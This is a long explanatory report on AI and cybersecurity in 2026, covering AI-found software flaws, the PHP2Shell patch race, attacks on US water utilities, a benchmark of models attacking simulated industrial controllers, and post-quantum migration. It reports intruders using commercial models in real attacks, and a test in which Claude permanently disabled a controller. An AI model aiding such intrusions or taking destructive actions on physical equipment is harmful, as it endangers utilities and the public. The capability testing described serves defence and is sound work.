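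Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the jump only partly to the better model. Between the two releases, engineers had built a system that sent many copies of a model to search different files, made each one prove its finding with a working test, and removed duplicates. They could then replace Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview and keep everything else. The ratings also need careful reading, because Mozilla rates a flaw high if its symptoms suggest an attacker might be able to use it, without building an exploit to check. A single such flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser.

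Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Yet in Mosk's data, Cloudflare published no CVEs in April or May and about one a month afterwards. A company that mostly runs its software on its own servers can fix a flaw without asking customers to install a patch, so it has less reason to publish a CVE.

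Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes how the company kept the findings manageable. About 50 AI agents searched at once, each for one type of flaw in one part of the code. A separate agent, which could not report flaws of its own, tried to disprove each finding. Another checked whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty code. Curl's maintainers had to do this last check themselves for the 45 reports they received.

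### Why staffed firms can keep up

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla warned other teams that they might have to "reprioritize everything else", which an employer can require of its staff but nobody can require of volunteers. Firefox is itself open-source, so Mozilla's advantage over volunteer projects came from its paid staff rather than from keeping its code secret.

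A company that searches its own code can also control how fast findings arrive. In Faghani's model, triage gets worse as a backlog grows, so it helps that a firm can pause its scanner for a week while its engineers catch up. Curl could slow its reports only by refusing them from everyone for a month. The firm also pays for both the search and the repair, which gives it a reason to keep them in balance, while an outsider who scans a volunteer's project pays only for the search.

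The Linux Foundation's figures fit this explanation, though one organisation is weak evidence. It was a launch partner, but it depends on many outside contributors to maintain the projects it hosts. Its published flaws barely rose, from 8.9 per month before the launch to 9.5 per month from June to September.

Staff and money do not remove every delay. Cloudflare let the model write some patches and found that a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. It also reports that some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication, which is impossible if testing for side effects takes a day. Cloudflare recommends designing systems so that an attacker cannot reach a flaw, or cannot get far by using it, which makes delays in patching less dangerous.

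A Palo Alto Networks release in May contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and the companies that use its firewalls had to test and install them. Mosk has no data on how many companies did so.

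## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the race to install a fix

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released patches for two critical flaws, which soon became known together as PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server. Everyone from large hosting companies to the owners of half-forgotten blogs had to install the patches, which attackers could also study.

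### Two years from suspicion to patch

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, gives the history of the problem in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed signs of a deeper problem, but nobody could show how an attacker would use it. The security team considered several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing many add-on developers to change their code. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stopped and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

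AI-assisted research ended the stalemate. In late July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that an outsider could exploit the old problem, and the same day OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. The security company Wiz followed with a report on 24 August. The Foundation had already had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full danger clear.

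A human developer had therefore noticed the weakness two years earlier, and the new research proved that somebody could exploit it. Skill at developing exploits makes a model dangerous in the wrong hands, but here it gave maintainers a reason to repair the weakness first.

Three reports within two weeks described the same cause, which is also a striking overlap. In the records that Ablon and Bogart studied, outsiders found fewer than 6% of a private group's flaws in a typical year. This case involves one famous program under unusually close examination, so it cannot establish a new rate, but it suggests that a capable attacker could have found the same problem that summer.

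### How the secret got out

The Foundation's staff worked on the fix through weekends and eventually around the clock. They planned to give it privately to the companies that run the most web servers, and to others that distribute PHP, before a public release on 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and that copies kept spreading after the firm deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, and says it could not have moved faster because developers were still packaging the fix.

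Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built packages of open-source software, published versions containing the fix before the official release. The Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. If attackers already had a working exploit, the early release protected Chainguard's customers and did little harm to anyone else, but if not, it gave attackers a head start on building one.

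Embargoes become harder to keep as more organisations join them. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 participants and 63% with 100. But leaving out a large hosting company would expose all its customers on the day of the release.

As a precaution, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services.

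### When the attacks began

Reports disagree by several days about when attacks started, mostly because they count different things. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives the earliest date, 17 October, when Amazon saw attempts against its decoy servers. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) includes figures from Cloudflare. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) logs attacks on the security company's own decoys. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes the first known break-ins.

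| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | First attempts against Amazon's decoys |
| 20 | CVE numbers leak |
| 21, before the announcement | Thousands of attempts on Cloudflare's network in 10 hours |
| 21, after the announcement | Hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours |
| 22 | Millions of attempts; German, Dutch and Japanese officials know of no success |
| 23–24 | Most of the break-ins at 24 firewalls, which became public days later |
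| 28 | First successful attack on a GreyNoise decoy |

Security companies often use the word "exploitation" for any attempt, whether or not it works, so exploitation could start "days before patches" even though the Foundation had seen no working exploit on 21 October. The attempts against Amazon's decoys came three days before the CVE numbers leaked, so the leak cannot explain them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that some skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. GreyNoise's first sighting, on the morning of 21 October, does not contradict Amazon's, because GreyNoise's figures begin that day.

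The millions of attempts were also less serious than they sound. By 28 October, GreyNoise had logged about 209,000 attempts and 414 attacking addresses, or roughly 500 attempts per address. Two attempts had succeeded, both from the same address. The number of successes reached six a day later, but GreyNoise confirms successes only on its own deliberately vulnerable machines, so none of the six had a real victim.

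### How much harm followed

The most serious known attack was small and carefully aimed. The security company Dream found that an intruder, whom it believes to be Chinese, had compromised 24 firewalls from a list of 240 targets. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, counts 25 firewalls and management servers, and reports that their maker, Palo Alto Networks, confirmed attacks on a small number of customers. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the intruder only left a way to return. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream could not determine how far the intruder got there, but thinks they probably took passwords and kept their access.

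The intruder had help from AI. Dream found traces of Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The intruder had adapted the exploit to this make of firewall rather than copying a public one.

These break-ins are consistent with what officials said on 22 October, because most of them happened over the following two days. They also show that such early assurances deserve little weight. Dream's findings became public only several days after the attacks, and other careful intruders may have gone unnoticed.

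Even so, the mass attack that many people expected did not come. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster and that the flaws seemed harder to exploit than it had thought. A researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day, but the difficulty probably stopped people who hoped to run one ready-made program against every website they could find.

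In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Whittaker thinks the embargo largely worked and everyone was also lucky. Both could be true, and nobody can say how much of the calm came from early patching at the big hosts, how much from the shutdowns and how much from the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Organisations had to decide whether to go offline before anyone knew how great that difficulty would be. The same leak could have done much more damage with a different flaw.

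Many servers will also remain exposed. An analysis by VirusTotal, a service that examines suspicious files, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) ran versions that the PHP project no longer fixes, and only 85,000 had the latest release available before the emergency. These counts show where PHP is running, but not whether each machine is vulnerable. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

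Two days after the emergency release, someone publicly disclosed another serious PHP flaw. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the patch was still pending on 19 November. For nearly four weeks, therefore, attackers could read about the flaw while users had no official fix to install.

### From patch to exploit

A skilled person used to need days or weeks to turn a published patch into an exploit, which gave users some time to update. An AI model can now do much of that work.

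The publishing software WordPress released an emergency patch for a flaw on Friday 17 July 2026. Attackers were exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The speed alone does not prove that they used AI, but it leaves little time for anyone who updates by hand. A small business that waited until Monday to install the patch would have been exposed all weekend.

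The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that attackers may not even need the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his argument that AI agents can build working exploits from public clues about a flaw, so embargoes protect open-source projects less than they used to and maintainers need to write and release patches faster. The PHP case supports this only in part. The Foundation said that the leaked video sped up attempts to build an exploit, but that none of the attempts it examined on the evening of 20 October worked. The embargo still provided some time after it began to fail, though perhaps only hours.

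Shorter disclosure deadlines are one response, but the PHP case shows their risk. The fix came 71 days after Calif's report, within the usual 90. Anthropic's coming 30-day target would have expired on 10 September, or on 24 September with the 14-day extension, still almost four weeks before the patch was ready. Publishing details then would have left users with no official fix. Waiting was also risky, because Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on day 67.

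Anthropic's seven-day target for flaws already under attack would have expired on 24 October, counting from Amazon's first sighting, and the patch came out three days before that. This was possible only because the work had been going on since August. A project that first learns of a flaw when the attacks begin would have to do all that work in a week, and a hurried patch is more likely to be wrong.

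Anthropic usually waits 30 days after a patch is released before publishing the full technical details. The wait still helps against attackers who cannot work out the flaw themselves, but not against those who can do so in an afternoon. Users who treat the 30 days as time to spare will install the patch far too late.

Deadlines for installing patches can also start too late. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the PHP flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch them, which is strict by most organisations' standards. But Dream's intruder had carried out most of the firewall attacks before CISA listed the flaws.

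### One operator, many agents

GreyNoise reported that in late August 2026 a single operator used hundreds of AI agents to compromise at least 440 PaperCut installations. That is about 18 times the number of firewalls that Dream found, although far more machines run PHP than PaperCut.

The number of machines with a flaw is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The damage also depends on how easily an attacker can reuse an exploit on the next target, and AI agents may make this easier by adapting the exploit slightly for each one. The intruders' aims also differed. The PaperCut operator sought many victims, while the other intruder chose 240 firewalls in a few countries and then concentrated on one organisation. The comparison covers only what investigators found, and quiet intruders are harder to find.

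Neither campaign was typical of the autumn. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it described as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Good practice includes installing patches promptly, but also strong passwords and careful settings, which an emergency release cannot provide.

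Figures from Japan suggest a similar trend. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but Amazon first saw the PHP attacks the day after this period ended, so PHP2Shell is very unlikely to explain the rise. The true increase in attacks may be smaller or larger than the figures suggest, because reports reach the regulator some time after the breaches, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

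### Getting fixes onto machines faster

Automatic updates would help most where the software's maker can reach its users directly. In April 2026 cPanel, whose software manages web-hosting servers, had a patch ready about 28 hours after it confirmed a serious flaw. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) later reported that more than 98% of servers were running an updated version.

PHP's developers cannot send a fix directly to everyone who runs it. Linux distributions, hosting companies and device makers package PHP for their own customers, and the owner of a firewall may not know that it contains PHP. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) therefore asks these suppliers to make updating practical by default, so that customers do not need to be experts. Some equipment, such as the controllers in a waterworks, cannot be updated quickly whatever its supplier does.

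An automatic update can also break every machine that receives it, so its safety depends on how well it was tested. Fear of breaking websites delayed the PHP fix. If developers could test a risky change against many websites and add-ons within hours, they would have less reason to argue about it for months. The Foundation now has test environments for every platform PHP supports and uses AI to check reports, though a person still works on every patch. The security team is also changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

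Other defenses work before a patch arrives, or without one. The security company Wordfence released firewall protection on the same day as the WordPress patch, according to its *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). The firewall blocks suspicious requests before they reach the faulty code, so it can protect a website whose owner has not installed the patch. But attacks started after 90 minutes, so even same-day protection may have come too late for some websites. Attackers may also find a form of the request that the firewall does not recognise.

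Separate layers of defence inside a system do not depend on such timing. On the Palo Alto firewalls, the intruder could not gain full control through the PHP flaws alone and also had to exploit a flaw in Linux. Fixing either the PHP flaws or the Linux flaw would have limited the damage. Taking a website offline is the crudest defence, and it works, but a bank cannot do it every time a rumour spreads.

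This work costs money, and much of the software is free. Whittaker notes that PHP receives more and more flaw reports while its number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies do not pay their share. OpenSSF wants funders to pay for testing and maintenance as well as audits. In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the audit that led to the first sign of the problem, but the small team that had to fix it was already busy with other work. By August 2026 the Foundation could afford to put several people on the repair full-time, and they finished it in ten weeks.

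## Water and power systems

Waterworks and power stations are harder to patch than websites, whose owners can usually install a patch in minutes and go back to the old version if the new one fails. These plants depend on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, work out what the pumps, valves or heaters should do, and send the commands. An update that stops a controller may also stop the pumps it controls. Tim Conway of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says such infrastructure "can't simply be rebooted or patched on the fly".

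Controllers also stay in service for decades. *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, an overview by the security company SimSpace, points out that some may be older than the people who work with them, and that their designers expected them to be isolated from other networks. Utilities have since connected many of them so that staff and contractors can monitor equipment remotely. Manufacturers stop issuing patches for models they no longer support, so the patch gap for any flaw found later lasts until someone replaces the device.

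Many controllers lack protections that are standard on websites, and some carry out commands without checking who sent them. Searching for weaknesses is also risky, because unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial equipment and a careless test may cause an outage. The utilities that manage these systems are often small, with few or no security specialists. Outside contractors set up much of the equipment, and the utility may not have a complete record of the connections they made.

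### The attacks of summer 2026

In late July 2026, intruders began locking US water utilities out of their controllers. A 30 July warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), says that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Operators could no longer monitor some equipment or, in some cases, control it. The effects included flooding and a loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. At least one organisation also found altered programs on its controllers at several sites. An alert from CISA (2026) the same day adds that some utilities had to tell residents to boil their water and some had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period.

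The published totals count different things. Attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). Michigan reported attacks on nine, all of which kept operating safely, according to Associated Press' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). By 10 August the attackers had disrupted utilities in at least 12 states, according to *Coordinated Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), a briefing by the security company Cyware. CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA's figure counts targets, many of which may not have been harmed.

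It is not certain who was responsible. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that US agencies had been tracking a group they believe is linked to Iran, and that the group had targeted controllers in government facilities, water systems and energy since at least March. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a water-industry memo that mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that Iran was behind the Minnesota attacks. Three weeks later, reporters still described the Iranian link as suspected.

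Neither the FBI and EPA's warning nor CISA's alert mentions AI, and the attackers did not need it. On 3 August, the security company Forescout counted 2,844 controllers in the United States, all from one manufacturer, that anyone could reach over the internet. Forescout told The Hacker News that an intruder could have caused the reported effects without exploiting any flaw (*Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities*, 2026). Better models found thousands of flaws for Project Glasswing's partners, but finding flaws would not prevent an intrusion that exploits none.

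Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that intruders used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in an earlier attack on a water utility near Monterrey, Mexico. They seriously compromised the utility's office network and then tried to attack its control systems. Most of the techniques were already well known, but the speed at which the models put them to use stood out, according to *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, the industrial security company that investigated the attack.

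On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. The passage quoted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) lists government and law enforcement among the targets, but not water or power. The FBI did not say who the attackers were. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure operators. Officials have confirmed both disruptive attacks on water systems and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, but they did not link the two in these statements.

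### Tests on real and simulated equipment

A Help Net Security article argues that attackers' ignorance of how industrial plants work has protected the plants better than their defenses have. An intruder who reaches a controller still has to know which of its many values matters and how the plant will respond to a change. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether AI models could work this out on their own.

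The experiment connected each of four commercial controllers to four simulated processes, such as filling a tank or heating a liquid. Each AI model received a controller's network address, a description of the process, some live readings and a harmful goal. It then had an hour and up to 100 actions to push the process into a harmful state and hold it there for 30 seconds. Five models each made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of controller and process.

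| Model | Successful attempts, out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 |

The models succeeded in 75 of 240 attempts, and GPT-5.5 made about half of the successful ones. Of the 165 failures, 98 ended before the model had read any usable data from the controller, nearly all of them on the same two devices. In another 62, the model changed a value that affected the process but could not keep it in the harmful state. When the researchers supplied more detailed readings, successes rose from 38 to 57 in 90 matched attempts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar equipment and limited information hold back current models, but that operators should not rely on either for lasting protection.

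The models in the experiment started with a connection to the controller. Getting that connection is the hardest part of many intrusions, though it was easy in the summer attacks. The plants were also simulated, with no operator to notice a strange reading and take over by hand. But GPT-5.5 is older than the models that solved AISI's hardest range in December, so the results may understate what the best models can now do.

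AISI has also tested models on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It was the second range that Mythos Preview completed. Like the institute's other early ranges, it was undefended, and the model started inside the network.

In October the security company Frenos published a larger test that is harder to interpret. Ten models received information about industrial targets and had to plan attacks on them, but not carry them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a working plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models managed 18% to 32%. The strongest foreign open-weight model reached 36%, and the strongest American open-weight model 5%. Frenos did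 not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or find out whether the low scorers lacked the skill or refused to help. The company also sells AI-based security testing for industrial systems (CIO Influence, *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*), so it gains if operators are worried. Its researchers used simple tools to guide the models, and better tools might have raised the scores.

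Taking over a controller's own software is still much harder. In a test published in September, Forescout asked Claude to adapt a known exploit from one controller to a similar model. Claude succeeded, but an expert researcher had to steer it away from dead ends and supply missing information. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $536. When the researchers asked for something more ambitious, Claude permanently disabled the device. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Both were well behind the most capable models by then.

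The exploit test had the most reassuring result of the four, but it offers little reassurance to a utility with exposed controllers. An intruder who can already send ordinary commands to a controller does not need to rewrite its software, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in most of its attempts using only ordinary commands.

### A billion dollars of access

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September 2026, promises $1 billion in subsidized access to its cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that run essential services with little money for security. OpenAI wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months. Water and electricity operators are among the groups that get priority, along with local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. Elsewhere the announcement describes the whole $1 billion as subsidized access,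 so it is unclear how much will pay for people who can help.

The programme includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of US public bodies about threats and helps them respond to attacks. A first group of public-sector and water-system defenders will get the models, guided training and hands-on help. They are supposed to learn to check findings, decide which matter most and organise repairs in a way other members could copy.

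OpenAI says its models can review old code, analyse suspicious activity, confirm and rank vulnerabilities, and write and test fixes. A utility with one overworked technician could benefit just from having a model separate the two alerts that matter each night from the 200 that do not. But most of the remedies the FBI and EPA recommended in July also need things a model cannot supply.

| Recommended step | Where a model could help | What the utility still needs |
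|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the public internet | Reading network records and settings to list exposed devices | Someone to find unrecorded modems, and a secure gateway for remote access |
| Check controllers for altered programs | Comparing each program with a trusted copy and explaining the differences | A trusted copy, and an engineer who knows the plant |
| Set the controller's key switch to block changes | Very little | A visit to each site |
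| Practise running the plant by hand | Drafting instructions | Enough trained staff |
| Replace devices that no longer get patches | Tracking models and retirement dates | Money, and time to install the new ones |

Testing a fix safely also requires a spare controller or a good simulation. Forescout's ruined device was in a laboratory, where the loss did not matter. The company believes that an authorised AI agent taking a wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate danger than an agent deciding to attack by itself. It recommends that experts check AI output before any safety-critical decision.

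AISI had engineers and security specialists when it used models to check its own settings, but few small utilities have either. They may also hesitate to give an AI company details of their plants. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky expects the industrial knowledge building up in public models to eventually help attackers, though no one has yet observed this.

OpenAI had already offered the states and utilities hit in the summer up to $1 million in free credits, model access and technical help. If that was the total, an equal split among the roughly 100 systems targeted in July would have given each about $10,000. OpenAI says teams used the help to review code and settings and confirm fixes while the water kept running, but it gives no figures for how many took part or what they fixed.

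No measured security result from the programme appears to have been published by early December. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine for defending civilian infrastructure, but no results from that appear to have been published either. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in a month. This figure measures use, which can include tokens a model processes without making progress.

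### Do these operators need better models?

The obvious objection to the programme is that small utilities already knew what to do, or could easily have found out. The federal advisory on attacks against controllers dates from April, and the FBI (2026) and its partners updated it on 22 July, days before the first reports from Minnesota. Thousands of controllers were still exposed in August. If utilities did not act on a free warning because nobody had time to visit the pumping stations, a free model will not solve that problem.

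Government support for this work had also been shrinking. CISA lost more than a third of its staff in 2025, and funding cuts changed how local governments and their utilities pay for security, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that after the summer attacks, support grew for minimum security standards, more money and better information sharing. At the end of August, in a move closer to what the July warning called for, the White House launched Project Watershed 250, which brings in private-sector experts to help water utilities secure their control systems.

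OpenAI partly concedes the point, writing that access is "only useful" if defenders have the training and support to use it. Its best reply is that a model can help scarce experts serve more utilities. An adviser who spends two days reading a utility's network records might need only an hour with a model's help, and could then advise more utilities each week. The need is also likely to grow. The summer's intruders mostly locked operators out, which is disruptive but easy to notice. If models can supply the knowledge of how a plant works that intruders lack, as PLCBench suggests, the next intruders to find an open controller could do more damage with it.

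Some of the access might do more good if it went to the utilities' contractors and equipment manufacturers instead of the utilities themselves. The FBI noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups supplied by outside companies, and *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT*, from the water sector's information-sharing center, WaterISAC, urges utilities to contact those companies. An attacker who breaks into one shared set-up can repeat the attack on others, but a contractor who finds the mistake can correct it for every customer. Contractors and manufacturers are also more likely than a small town to have technical staff, spare controllers and the original code.

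The objection is right about the known attacks, because disconnecting the controllers would have done more than any model. OpenAI and MS-ISAC could measure whether access speeds up that work, and they could do so without revealing any utility's weaknesses. They could count the exposed controllers at utilities in the pilot and at similar utilities outside it, then count again after six months. The comparison group is necessary because the summer's attacks will have frightened some operators into disconnecting their controllers anyway.

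## Replacing cryptography and unsafe code

Taking a waterworks controller off the internet protects it even from flaws that nobody has found. Owners of equipment that must stay connected can get some of the same protection by replacing a weak component, which removes every flaw that depended on it. If defenders have the long-run advantage because the number of flaws is finite, replacement helps them by reducing that number without anyone having to search for flaws. AI has made it more urgent to replace the cryptography that protects internet traffic, and may make it cheaper to replace old software that mishandles memory.

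### The disclosure of December 2026

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them. It protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi, and helps secure cars and city power grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Each method depends on a mathematical problem that should take an outsider impractically long to solve. Cryptographers have rarely proved that the problem is that hard. They trust it because skilled people have tried for years to solve it and failed, so a new, more capable kind of solver can undermine that trust.

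On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves and do not come from programming errors, so correcting a line of code will not remove them. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

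The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

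The public had first heard of the discoveries three days earlier, on 2 December, when three US agencies issued a joint statement. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". One of the three was the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. The same day, it advised operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

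Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the discovery was new and valid, and that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

### What a switch involves

NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines post-quantum methods as algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day solve the mathematical problems that much of today's cryptography relies on. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. They use different mathematics from the methods they replace, so they also avoid the weaknesses that the AI companies found.

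A bank that wants to switch must first find everywhere it uses the old methods, including its website, card terminals, backups and programs written by suppliers. Both ends of a connection need the new method, so the bank cannot drop the old one until its customers and partners are ready. The new methods also take more space. A signature under one of NIST's standards takes 3,309 bytes at the middle security level, compared with 64 for a common type of signature today, and a small chip or a fixed message format may not have room for the larger one. Finally, the bank has to turn off the old method, because a system that still accepts it may be open to attack.

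Manufacturers sometimes build the method for checking software updates permanently into a chip, so the owner has to buy a new device to switch to new cryptography. The NSA warned that organisations which keep buying equipment without the new protections may face "costly hardware replacement", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agency's guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for systems that cannot be upgraded yet.

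Replacing encryption is more urgent than replacing signatures in one respect, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption can be broken. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. Switching to a new method doesn't protect messages an eavesdropper has already copied. If a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and switches in 2030, the records it sends in 2029 depend on the old method remaining unbroken until 2049.

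An executive order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. Their most important systems must use the new methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. Some other timetables changed in December. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old standards. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that US national security systems already had a deadline of 1 January.

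| Whose timetable | Before December 2026 | Change in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | Several years away | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| NIST, retiring the old standards | 2035, in a draft from 2024 | Faster timetable promised |
| NSA, national security systems | Next deadline 1 January 2027 | Call to speed up immediately |
| NCSC, highest-priority UK systems | End of 2030 | None |

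Whitehouse said that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. That is a far better start than defenders usually have when someone finds a serious weakness. But a few large websites and browsers carry much of the internet's traffic, so the figure is a poor guide to how many organisations have switched. It also excludes digital signatures, which an organisation may not have switched even if it has switched its encryption.

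No one can be certain that the replacement will last, either. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The company said the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST assessed the work and remains confident in its standards. Outside cryptographers called the research interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

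NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats the ability to change algorithms as part of the migration. A bank that records where it uses cryptography and lets its engineers choose the algorithm through a setting could make the next switch much faster. If it writes the new algorithm into hundreds of programs instead, it would have to change those programs again at the next switch.

### Announcing a weakness without the details

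Unlike most patches, the switch to post-quantum cryptography does not help attackers find the weaknesses it removes, because NIST published the replacements years before these discoveries and for a different reason. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore warn everyone without revealing the method to attackers.

Because of the warning, rival laboratories now know that a search of this kind can succeed. But without it, defenders would have had no new reason to hurry, and Whitehouse said that some organisations had been treating the old deadlines as optional.

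Without details about the weakened methods, defenders cannot tell what to replace first. A hospital that can afford to replace half its devices this year would want to start with those that use these methods. The NSA's guidance lists algorithms to remove from national security systems, but it does not say that anyone has broken them, and the agency had never approved them for those systems.

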